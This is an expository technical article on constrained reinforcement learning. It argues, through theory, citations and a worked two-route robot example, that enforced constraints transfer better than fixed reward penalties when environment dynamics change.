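# Enforced Constraints versus Fixed Reward Penalties When the Dynamics Change

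## Constraints, penalties and learning either from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward rarely covers everything the designers care about. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for arriving early should also stay off the railway tracks. Designers have two common ways to add such a rule. They can impose a constraint, which is a limit that applies no matter how much reward the robot could gain by breaking it. Or they can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot breaks the rule, which a large enough gain elsewhere can offset. Often nobody can write the rule down exactly. A learning algorithm can then try to infer it from demonstrations by someone who already follows it, and represent it as either a constraint or a penalty.

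A constraint and a penalty may reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour equally well in the place where the demonstrations happened. Elsewhere they can produce different behaviour, for instance on an icy road, where the same turn of the wheel takes the car to a different place.

### Rewards, dynamics and budgets

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are the transition dynamics. A policy π is a rule for behaviour, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. Write J(π,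 f) for the expected discounted total of any quantity f under the policy π:

J(π, f) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the largest J(π, r).

The role of the dynamics is easier to see with the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. In the normalised form that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use, it is

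μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one over an infinite horizon. J(π, f) is then the μ-weighted average of f, divided by 1 − γ. If the floor turns slippery and the agent keeps its old policy, r(s, a) stays the same for every state and action, but μ shifts, which changes the reward and damage the agent can expect.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget ε to this. The cost function is separate from the reward and measures how far a state or action counts against a constraint. The budget is the largest expected total cost that the constraint allows. The agent maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε.

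A budget of zero makes the constraint hard. Since costs are never negative, the agent must have no chance of entering a state with positive cost. A budget above zero makes the constraint soft. If entering some state costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, then, ignoring discounting, a policy may enter that state on one run in ten. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it. The size of the cost matters only under a soft constraint, because a hard constraint forbids the same states whether they cost 1 or 1,000.

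### A multiplier that moves and a weight that does not

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn it into a series of ordinary MDPs by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ. In the notation of Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent maximises over policies, and the multiplier minimises, the expression

J(π, r − λc) + λε

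For any fixed λ, this is an unconstrained problem with reward r − λc, because the term λε does not depend on the policy. The objective can be rearranged as J(π, r) − λ[J(π, c) − ε]. When a policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, so the minimisation raises λ until exceeding the budget no longer improves the objective. When a policy is under budget, λ falls, to zero if necessary. The value at which λ settles is the optimal multiplier, λ*. Either the agent uses exactly its budget, or λ* is zero and the constraint does not affect the optimum. Economists call λ* a shadow price, which is roughly the extra reward available from one more unit of budget. It depends on the transition dynamics, since these determine how much reward the agent can obtain per unit of cost.

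Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget. The theorem does not directly cover a hard constraint, which sets the budget to zero, because no policy can have a negative cost.

Now suppose that a designer solves the constrained problem, notes down λ*, and throws the budget away. What remains is an agent that maximises J(π, r − wc), where w is a penalty weight fixed at the old λ*. In the environment where the designer did the calculation this need change nothing. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), put the difference between the two set-ups in one place: in the constrained problem, the solver adjusts λ so that the constraint holds. Someone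 who already knew λ* could solve the constrained problem through the penalised one. (There can be ties. Where the best constrained policy mixes a risky and a safe course of action, the two score equally under the penalised reward, and the penalty alone does not fix the mixture.)

With a budget, λ rises as the agent's violations increase. A designer who fixes the penalty weight loses this feedback, because the weight stays the same however much the agent violates the constraint.

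### Two inverse problems

So far the designer has known the reward and the cost. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function under which a set of demonstrations is optimal, given the states, the actions, and the transition dynamics or a simulator of them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem to MDPs in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

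That set is large. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. A popular remedy is maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It assumes that the demonstrator follows each trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The learner then picks the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. This narrows the choice, but a reward that fits under one set of dynamics may still lead to the wrong behavior under another. Earlier researchers got rewards to transfer by collecting demonstrations under several sufficiently different dynamics, which takes a lot of work. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse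 Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that work by choosing which dynamics to collect demonstrations under.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) assumes that the demonstrator was solving a CMDP. The learner usually knows the reward, and often the budget, and has to infer the cost function. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) still use this setup in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, where the learner can observe rewards but not costs.

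The learner can infer a constraint here because it knows the reward. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the demonstrator takes the upper one although the reward favours the quicker lower one. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. An agent that only maximises the reward takes the lower bridge and heads for the lion. An agent that notices the demonstrator giving up reward can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge, without knowing what. If the reward were also unknown, the learner could equally suppose that the demonstrator preferred the upper bridge. Liu and colleagues assume the reward is known because too many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour.

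Even so, the inferred constraint is far from unique. Liu and colleagues draw one demonstrated detour and three different forbidden regions, all consistent with it. In the cartoon, the learner could forbid the near end of the lower bridge, the far end, or the whole bridge. The scale of the cost is also ambiguous, because multiplying a cost function and its budget by ten leaves the constraint unchanged but shrinks λ* to a tenth. Demonstrations can therefore identify at best the product λ*c, not λ* and c separately.

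ICRL adds a layer of optimisation to IRL. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats IRL as a game in which one player picks rewards that favour the demonstrator over the learned policy, and the other picks policies that do well under those rewards. In ICRL, the policy player has to solve a constrained problem each time, so the method nests three optimisations, over the cost function, the Lagrange multiplier and the policy.

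### From forbidden states to a neural classifier

Much later ICRL work starts from the method of Scobee and Sastry, which suits worlds small enough to list every state. The learner begins with a nominal model, which contains the environment and the reward but not the unknown constraint. Under the maximum entropy assumption, this model predicts how often a demonstrator would follow each trajectory. If no demonstration crosses a state, forbidding that state removes all trajectories through it and spreads their probability over the rest, which makes the demonstrations more likely. The best such state to forbid is therefore one that many predicted trajectories cross.

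Taken literally, this recipe forbids everything the demonstrator did not do, because each further prohibition raises the likelihood slightly. Scobee and Sastry instead add prohibitions one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment, and always choose the one that removes the most probability. They stop when the next prohibition would hardly bring the predicted behaviour closer to the observed behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The resulting set is small, but not provably the smallest or the best. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but the greedy search is guaranteed to remove at least about 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

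In their simulated test, on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the search found only true prohibitions, but not all of them. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make anyway. Demonstrations can't reveal a ban that doesn't change what the demonstrator does. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the method located the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden. The derivation is exact only for deterministic dynamics, where each action has a single possible outcome, and it assumes that no demonstration violates the constraint.

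Listing states is hopeless for a simulated robot whose state consists of 113 numbers, which is what Anwar and colleagues wanted to handle. They replaced the list with a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output between 0 and 1 estimates whether an action is feasible in a state. The cost is then 1 − ζ. Training alternates between two steps:

- With the network fixed, the agent solves the constrained problem, adjusting its policy and the multiplier λ together.
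- With the policy fixed, the network's output goes up on the states and actions that the demonstrator visits and down on those that the current policy visits.

An extra term in the training objective pulls ζ towards 1. It serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, since without it the network could mark everything unfamiliar as forbidden. Anwar and colleagues wanted hard constraints, but the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every action has a small cost and a budget of zero would rule out every policy. They used a very small positive budget instead, which makes the constraint soft in practice, though it allows very little total cost.

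Both papers are now dated, although their ideas are still in use. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) replaced hard constraints with soft ones that the agent satisfies on average across episodes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska et al., 2026) applies a similar greedy likelihood search to demonstrators with different preferences. On a 6-by-6 grid, it found the forbidden water tiles but repeated the earlier search's error by also forbidding several harmless tiles that no demonstrator had happened to visit.

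A separate approach, constrained inverse optimal control, works from the mathematical conditions that any optimal trajectory must satisfy. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) write in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that this approach needs little data but typically requires the dynamics to be known in advance, while ICRL can handle unknown dynamics but often involves exploration that may violate the constraint being learned. Their method fits a local model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and uses it to generate higher-reward trajectories that the demonstrator passed up.

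### What to carry to a new environment

Yue and colleagues observe that most of this work tested a learned constraint in the environment it came from, called the source environment. The target environment is the new one, where the agent has to use what it learned. The case of interest is where the lion is still on the bridge but the transition dynamics have changed.

Whether to transfer a constraint or a penalty to a new environment became a real choice when Hugessen and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, ordinary IRL can replace ICRL by folding the multiplier into the cost. Yue and colleagues study this shortcut as inverse reward correction. The learner looks for a correction Δr that, when added to the known reward, makes the demonstrator's policy optimal without a constraint. A natural candidate is Δr = −λ*c, with λ* taken from the source environment.

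Which of the following, then, should someone who has finished learning take to the target environment?

- (a) The corrected reward, r + Δr, with its weight frozen. The agent simply maximises it, with no budget to meet and no multiplier to solve for.
- (b) The cost function c with its budget ε, enforced afresh. The agent solves the constrained problem again under the new dynamics and arrives at a new λ*. Anwar and colleagues did this when they took a classifier trained on one simulated robot and enforced it on two others.
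- (c) A penalty converted back into a constraint. The learner finds Δr by ordinary IRL, then treats −Δr as a cost function, gives it a budget and solves for a new multiplier in the target environment. Hugessen and colleagues describe this route for their own method, and Liu and colleagues list such a conversion as a direction for future work.

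## How the dynamics set the optimal multiplier

An agent that keeps the reward r − λ*c in a new environment is using a multiplier that was optimal for the old one. How much harm this does depends on how far the optimal multiplier moves when the transition dynamics change. We can determine this exactly for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because it can be rewritten as a linear program in which λ* has a simple geometric meaning.

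### The constrained problem as a linear program

A linear program maximises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. A CMDP does not have this form if the unknown is the policy. A different action early on changes the chance of reaching every later state, so J(π, r) and J(π, c) depend on π in a tangled way. If the unknown is the occupancy measure μ, both totals are plain weighted sums. As Liu and colleagues note, the constraint is linear in μ although it is not linear in π. The problem becomes:

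maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to

- Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ ε (the budget)
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′ (the flow constraints)
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and a sum without a subscript runs over all states and actions.

The left side of each flow constraint is how often the agent is in s′, and the right side is how often it starts there plus how often it arrives there from any state. The constraints rule out, for example, frequencies that put the agent on the far bank of a river without it ever crossing the bridge. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives these equations and shows how to recover a policy from any μ that satisfies them, by choosing each action in a state in proportion to its frequency there. The post credits the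 linear program to Eitan Altman's classic book on CMDPs.

The transition probabilities P appear in the flow constraints and nowhere else. New dynamics therefore leave r, c and ε alone and change only the flow constraints. (The starting distribution ρ sits in the same equations, so moving the agent's starting point can also matter.)

Each policy corresponds to a point with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. The flow constraints are linear, so the average of two occupancy measures that satisfy them also satisfies them, and the points therefore fill a convex polygon. Changing the dynamics changes the polygon's shape, but the budget remains a vertical line at ε.

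### The multiplier as a slope

Let V(ε) be the largest expected reward a policy can achieve within the budget ε. V never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget rules out fewer policies. It is also concave, so each additional unit of budget raises V by at most as much as the previous one.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, rest their proof of strong duality on this concavity. Take the best policy for one budget and the best policy for another, and average their occupancy measures. The result belongs to some policy, whose cost and reward are the averages of the two originals. That policy fits within the average budget, so V at the average budget is at least the average of the two values of V. Concavity gives strong duality if some policy also stays strictly below the budget, a requirement known as Slater's condition.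 In symbols, strong duality is the equation

V(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J(π, r) − λ[J(π, c) − ε] }

and the λ that attains the minimum is λ*. The result is less obvious than it looks, because the problem is not convex in the policy itself. The theorem covers discounted totals. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that the corresponding linear programs have no duality gap for undiscounted totals either, under suitable conditions.

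The slope follows in two lines. At λ*, no policy can make the expression in braces larger than V(ε). Rearranging, every policy π satisfies

J(π, r) ≤ V(ε) + λ*[J(π, c) − ε]

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope λ* through (ε, V(ε)). No policy lies above this line, so it touches the curve V from above at the budget ε. If V has no corner there, λ* is the slope of V at ε, which gives "shadow price" a precise meaning. If V has a corner there, a range of slopes fits, so λ* is not unique.

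New dynamics reshape the polygon and therefore V, so λ*, the slope of V at the budget, will usually change even if the budget stays the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) write in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the weights which bring the penalised problem close to the constrained one "depend on the transition probability of the MDP". Paternain and colleagues also say that, in any single environment, sweeping the weight traces out the same trade-offs between reward and cost as sweeping the budget, but that the relation between a particular weight and a particular budget "is not trivial".

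In a finite problem V consists of straight segments, and the budget usually falls somewhere along one of them. At its two ends are two deterministic policies, a safer one A and a riskier one B, and the best constrained policy mixes them. A mixture can be optimal at λ* only if A and B score equally under the reward r − λ*c, since otherwise the agent would do better to drop the lower-scoring one. Setting the two scores equal gives

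λ* = [J(B, r) − J(A, r)] / [J(B, c) − J(A, c)]

or the reward gained by going from A to B, divided by the cost gained. The agent follows B for a share (ε − J(A, c)) / (J(B, c) − J(A, c)) of the time, which uses up the budget exactly. The budget itself drops out of the formula for λ*, apart from selecting the segment. All four quantities in the formula depend on the dynamics.

### A short risky route and a long safe one

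An invented example makes the formula concrete. The numbers below come from hand arithmetic, not from an experiment.

A robot has to reach a goal for a reward of 14, and it loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps, for a return of 10, but the robot slips into a hazard with probability p = 0.20. A slip doesn't delay the robot, but it counts 1 against the constraint. The detour takes 8 steps, for a return of 6, and carries no risk. The constraint budget is 0.10, and there is no discounting.

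If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its expected return is 6 + 4q and its expected cost is 0.20q. The budget limits q to one half, and the best return is 8. The multiplier is

λ* = (10 − 6) / (0.20 − 0) = 20

Suppose a demonstrator behaves this way and a learner stores the lesson as a penalty of 20 per slip. The robot then goes to places where the goal, the reward deducted per step and the hazard's cost are unchanged, but the ground is different. In one, mud covers the detour. If each attempted step forward succeeds only two times in three, moving 8 steps forward takes 12 attempts on average, and the return falls to 2.

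| Dynamics | λ* | Best share of short route within budget | Return within budget | Short route with weight 20 | Return with weight 20 | Cost with weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: p = 0.20, detour of 8 steps | 20 | 50% | 8 | any share | 6 to 10 | 0 to 0.20 |
| p = 0.15 | 26.7 | 67% | 8.7 | always | 10 | 0.15 |
| p = 0.50 | 8 | 20% | 6.8 | never | 6 | 0 |
| Mud: p = 0.20, detour of 12 steps | 40 | 50% | 6 | always | 10 | 0.20 |
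| p = 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 10 | always | 10 | 0.05 |

In the row with p = 0.15, the robot exceeds its budget by 50% even though the short route has become safer. The penalty is 20 per slip. At p = 0.20, the expected penalty for each trip along the short route was 20 × 0.20 = 4, exactly the value of the four steps saved. At p = 0.15 it is only 3, while the steps saved are still worth 4, so the robot takes the short route every time. The risk per short-route trip has fallen by a quarter, but the robot makes twice as many of these trips as the demonstrator did.

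The smallest improvements in safety lead to the largest budget violations. At p = 0.199 the robot also takes the short route every time, and its expected cost is 0.199, almost twice the budget. It continues to exceed the budget until p falls to 0.10, below which it can take the short route every time and stay within the budget. A test on slightly safer ground is therefore close to the hardest case, though a designer might expect it to be easy.

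Worse ground has the opposite effect. At p = 0.50, a trip along the short route incurs 10 in penalties and saves 4, so the robot never takes it. This is safe but wasteful, since the budget would have allowed the short route on one trip in five, for a return of 6.8.

The mud doesn't change the hazard, but avoiding the hazard now reduces the reward by 8 instead of 4. The same fixed penalty no longer makes the detour worthwhile, so the robot incurs twice the budget. Checking only whether the hazard has changed would not reveal this problem.

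At p = 0.05 the constraint is slack. The robot can use the short route on every trip and stay within the budget, so λ* is zero. A weight of 20 is far above this optimum but does no harm, because the penalty of 1 per trip is less than the 4 that the short route saves. The robot would abandon the short route only if the weight were above 80.

The pattern holds for any CMDP with a single constraint, because V is concave. An agent with a fixed weight w raises its cost as long as the slope of V is greater than w. If w is below the new λ*, the agent goes past the budget. If w is above it, the agent stays within the budget, usually at the price of some reward. (Where several values of λ* fit, "below" means below all of them.)

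With a multiplier of exactly 20, the two routes tie in the source environment, so a small change is enough to make the robot prefer one of them. A cautious designer might therefore choose 25. In the source environment the robot then always takes the detour, which keeps it within the budget but no longer reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. Even this margin is too small at p = 0.15, where the short route scores 10 − 25 × 0.15 = 6.25 against 6 for the detour, and the robot takes the short route every time.

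How large a margin would be enough? Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, give an upper bound on λ*. Take any policy that stays strictly below the budget. Then λ* is at most the reward that the constrained optimum earns over and above that policy, divided by the policy's unused budget. With the detour as the safe policy, the bound in the source environment is (8 − 6) / 0.10 = 20, which is exact. If the designer does not know p, the most that the robot could ever earn is 10, and the bound becomes (10 − 6) / 0.10 = 40. A weight of 40 does keep the robot within its budget at any p, apart from the possibility of a tie, as long as the routes keep their lengths. In the mud the same calculation gives 80. So a safety margin also rests on an assumption about the dynamics, and the designer pays for it by giving up the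 short route in places where the budget allowed it. (Under a hard constraint the bound says nothing.)

Larger problems show similar sensitivity. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) traced the trade-off between return and cost on eight safety tasks and found the results highly sensitive to λ. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) rejects subtracting a weighted expected cost from the reward estimate because the expected cost varies too much with the environment, including with the hidden parameters that govern the dynamics. It instead uses a normalised safety term that always lies between −1 and 0.

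A single policy could also be trained to respect the budget under a range of dynamics, but the duality argument applies to only one set of dynamics at a time. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in an interval and the agent has to plan for the worst case. In this example, the duality gap can be positive, and it closes when the interval shrinks to a point.

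### A weight of 20 does not pick the mixture

In the first row of the table, the robot is in the source environment with the correct λ* as its penalty weight, but it still has no reason to behave like the demonstrator. The short route scores 10 − 20 × 0.20 = 6, the same as the detour, so taking the short route always, never or half the time are all optimal, at expected costs anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

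Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised reward at λ*, but a policy that maximises the penalised reward need not solve the constrained problem. Their example is a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem.

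A fixed-reward version replaces the two requirements with a fixed bonus for being in each region, while time at the base gives a reward of 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, the most that the map allows. If one bonus exceeds both 1 and the other bonus, the robot moves into that region and stays there. The only other case of interest is when both bonuses equal 1, the values of the optimal multipliers. Every location then gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the multipliers give no basis for choosing one.

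Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and the blog post both explain why such ties are common. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP often doesn't. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, the penalised problem has at least two solutions, and some of them are wrong. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins nothing on average, so knowing the opponent's equilibrium strategy doesn't tell you your own. The even mixture stands out because the opponent could adapt to any other strategy. In a CMDP the multiplier plays the role of the opponent, and fixing it removes the adaptation that singles out the correct policy.

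Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat λ as part of the state, so the agent learns a policy for every value of λ. It keeps updating λ while it operates and switches between these policies, so none of them has to solve the problem on its own. The researchers prove that in the long run the agent meets the requirements with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. In a simulated test, a robot had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four different regions, and all 100 runs met these requirements.

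For the two routes, the same rule would take the cost incurred on each trip minus 0.10, multiply it by a small step size, and add the result to λ. On average, a short trip raises λ in proportion to p − 0.10, and a detour lowers it in proportion to 0.10. In the source environment these changes are the same size, so short trips and detours alternate. At p = 0.15, a short trip raises λ by half as much as a detour lowers it, so the robot makes two short trips for every detour, and 67 per cent of its trips are short. At p = 0.50, a short trip raises λ by four times as much as a detour lowers it, so one trip in five is short. These are the shares in the table, and the designer did not need to know p. But the adjustment takes time, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy violates the constraint when λ changes too slowly.

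### What randomised policies change

Many algorithms in this field add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing its actions less predictably. Ying and colleagues prove that this bonus removes the tie, so that each value of λ has exactly one best policy, provided that every state gets at least a minimum share of visits. A frozen weight then determines the mixture in the source environment.

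An entropy bonus doesn't stop λ* from moving. If we treat the choice of route as a single decision and give its entropy a weight of 1, then with a penalty of 20 the robot takes the short route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(20p − 4)). At p = 0.20 this is one half, as it should be. At p = 0.15 it is 73 per cent, and the expected cost is 0.110 instead of 0.15. The expected cost gets little higher than this for any p while the detour stays at 8 steps, so slightly safer ground still causes a violation, but a mild one. In the mud the bonus hardly helps, because the robot takes the short route 98 per cent of the time and incurs an expected cost of 0.196. A larger bonus would reduce this violation too, but it would also make the robot choose more at random where one route is plainly better.

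According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), the smoothness that entropy provides appears only if the agent re-optimizes its policy for each λ. If the algorithm holds the policy fixed while it solves for λ, the solution is still either zero, when the policy is under budget, or the largest permitted value, when it is over.

### Problems where no weight works

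Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the most general case against fixed penalties in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*. Part of their case concerns a different failure from the one in the table, though the two are easy to confuse.

Their counterexample minimises cos x over x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a level ε between 0 and 1. Cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, arcsin ε. Replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty gives the objective cos x + w sin x, which is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an end. For w below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For w above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with slack but maximises cos x. At w = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives arcsin ε, not even the Lagrange multiplier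 at that point.

The environment does not change in this example. Fixed penalties fail here because the problem is not convex, and a weighted sum can reach only the ends of the curve of best trade-offs between the two quantities. This failure does not occur in a CMDP because its agent may randomise, which fills in the polygon and makes V concave. If we also allow randomisation in the cosine example and apply the limit to the average of sin x, the best choice becomes a coin toss between the two ends, and the right weight is 1. The tie at w = 1 then has the same cause as the robot's indifference at 20. So for any CMDP that satisfies Slater's condition, some weight makes the constrained optimum one of the best penalised policies, but that weight differs from one environment to another.

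Ramirez and colleagues come closer to this second problem when they discuss tuning. They trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None hit the 70 per cent target. A weight of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75 per cent or more. They accept that a finer search between the two might have succeeded. When they instead updated the multiplier during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid hit the target. They also note that penalty weights rarely transfer from one problem to another, because their effect depends on the scale and shape of the objective and the constraint, while a required level transfers more naturally. In the two-route example, the reward and cost functions are the same in every row, and changes in the dynamics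 alone move the right weight from 8 to 40 across the four rows where the constraint binds.

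## How large a penalty must be to act as a prohibition

Under the soft constraint, only one weight was useful in the source environment, and even that one produced a tie. A hard constraint works with a wider range of penalties, because the agent only has to keep off one of the routes, and any penalty that makes violation unprofitable achieves this.

To see how large the penalty has to be, suppose that some policy never violates the constraint, and recall that V(0) is the largest reward available with a budget of zero. A policy π that does violate the constraint scores J(π, r) − wJ(π, c) under the penalised reward. This is less than V(0) when

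w > [J(π, r) − V(0)] / J(π, c)

For every violating policy, the penalty weight must exceed the reward gained by violating divided by the expected violation, so the threshold is the largest value of this ratio. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the threshold is finite because it is the slope of V's first straight segment. For any weight above the threshold, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one.

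In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a similar result for deterministic systems, including continuous ones. They assume that an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within some fixed time. A hard constraint confines the agent to the states from which it can avoid failure forever, and there it faces an ordinary MDP. Safe and unsafe behaviour therefore don't tie the way they do under a soft constraint, and raising the penalty further doesn't change the optimal behaviour.

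Optimisation textbooks call a penalty exact if some finite weight reproduces the constrained solution. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives the standard theorem for a concave objective and a convex constraint. If the penalty subtracted from the objective is w times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, any w above λ* yields the constrained solutions. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also allows w to equal λ*, but a policy that violates the constraint can then tie with a safe one.

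A penalty on the excess applies only to violations beyond the agent's budget, so the designer still needs the budget to compute it. A penalty folded into the reward applies to every violation. The two are identical when the budget is zero, so a large weight can replace a hard constraint but not a soft one. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on the excess from their argument against fixed penalties.

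### From a threshold of 4 to a threshold of 8

In a variant of the two-route example, the short route enters the hazard every time and the budget is zero. The short route returns 10 at a cost of 1, and the detour returns 6 at no cost, so the threshold is (10 − 6) / 1 = 4. Suppose a learner stops at a weight of 5. In the source environment, the short route then scores 5 and the detour scores 6, so the robot always takes the detour, as the demonstrator did. A weight of 5,000 or an enforced ban would produce the same behavior there, so an observer could not tell which of the three the robot was using.

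If mud now lowers the detour's return to 2, the threshold rises to 8. The short route still scores 5, so the robot enters the hazard on every trip. If the designer had carried over the cost function with its budget of zero, the robot would have gone through the mud for a return of 2.

If the short route on dry ground enters the hazard only with probability p, the gain from violating is still 4, but the expected violation is p, so the threshold is 4/p. The threshold is 20 at p = 0.2 and 400 at p = 0.01. As under the soft constraint, a safer short route requires a heavier penalty, but a budget of zero rules out the short route at any p above zero.

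### Why no finite weight works for all dynamics

If the states, actions, rewards and cost function are held fixed, then for every finite penalty weight w there are transition dynamics under which a safe policy exists but every optimal policy for the penalised reward violates the constraint.

*Proof.* Choose a p above zero but below both 1 and 4/w. The short route then scores 10 − wp, which is more than 6, so the robot takes it and has a positive chance of entering the hazard. The detour is still available and carries no risk. ∎

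*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a related formula for tasks that end when the agent enters an unsafe state. The penalty is proportional to D/C, where D is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. In the paper's four-state example, C shrinks to zero as the randomness of the moves approaches one half, so the required penalty grows without limit.

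A fair objection to the proof is that its violations are tiny. At a weight of 400, the robot takes an unsafe route only if that route enters the hazard less than once in 100 trips. The penalised optimum must score at least V(0), so its expected violation is at most the reward it gains by violating, divided by w. If the designer knows that this gain can never exceed G, a weight of w keeps the expected violation at or below G/w under any dynamics that allow a safe policy, so a heavy penalty acts like a soft constraint with a small budget.

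But G also depends on the dynamics. In the example where the short route always enters the hazard, deeper mud lowers the probability f that each attempted step along the detour succeeds. The detour takes 8/f attempts on average and returns 14 − 8/f. The robot prefers the short route, and so enters the hazard on every trip, when f is below 8/(w + 4). For a weight of 1,000, that threshold is about one success in 125 attempts.

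Discounting puts a ceiling on G because it limits how much reward a long detour can lose, but it also shrinks the penalty for harm that arrives late. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses reward while it drives to the far end, gains reward while it falls off the edge, and pays the penalty only when it hits the ground. With a discounting time scale of 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, 13.7 if it lasts 2, and 39 if it lasts 3. Even with no randomness, a higher shelf is enough to make an adequate penalty inadequate. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest event in the sequence, which here would be leaving the shelf.

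A single weight can cover a whole family of dynamics if the designer is willing to restrict the family. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume deterministic dynamics in which failure follows at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable. After a failure, the agent receives −C on every step forever. The optimal policy then never fails as long as

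C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards per step. The dynamics enter only through H. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C has to exceed about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500.

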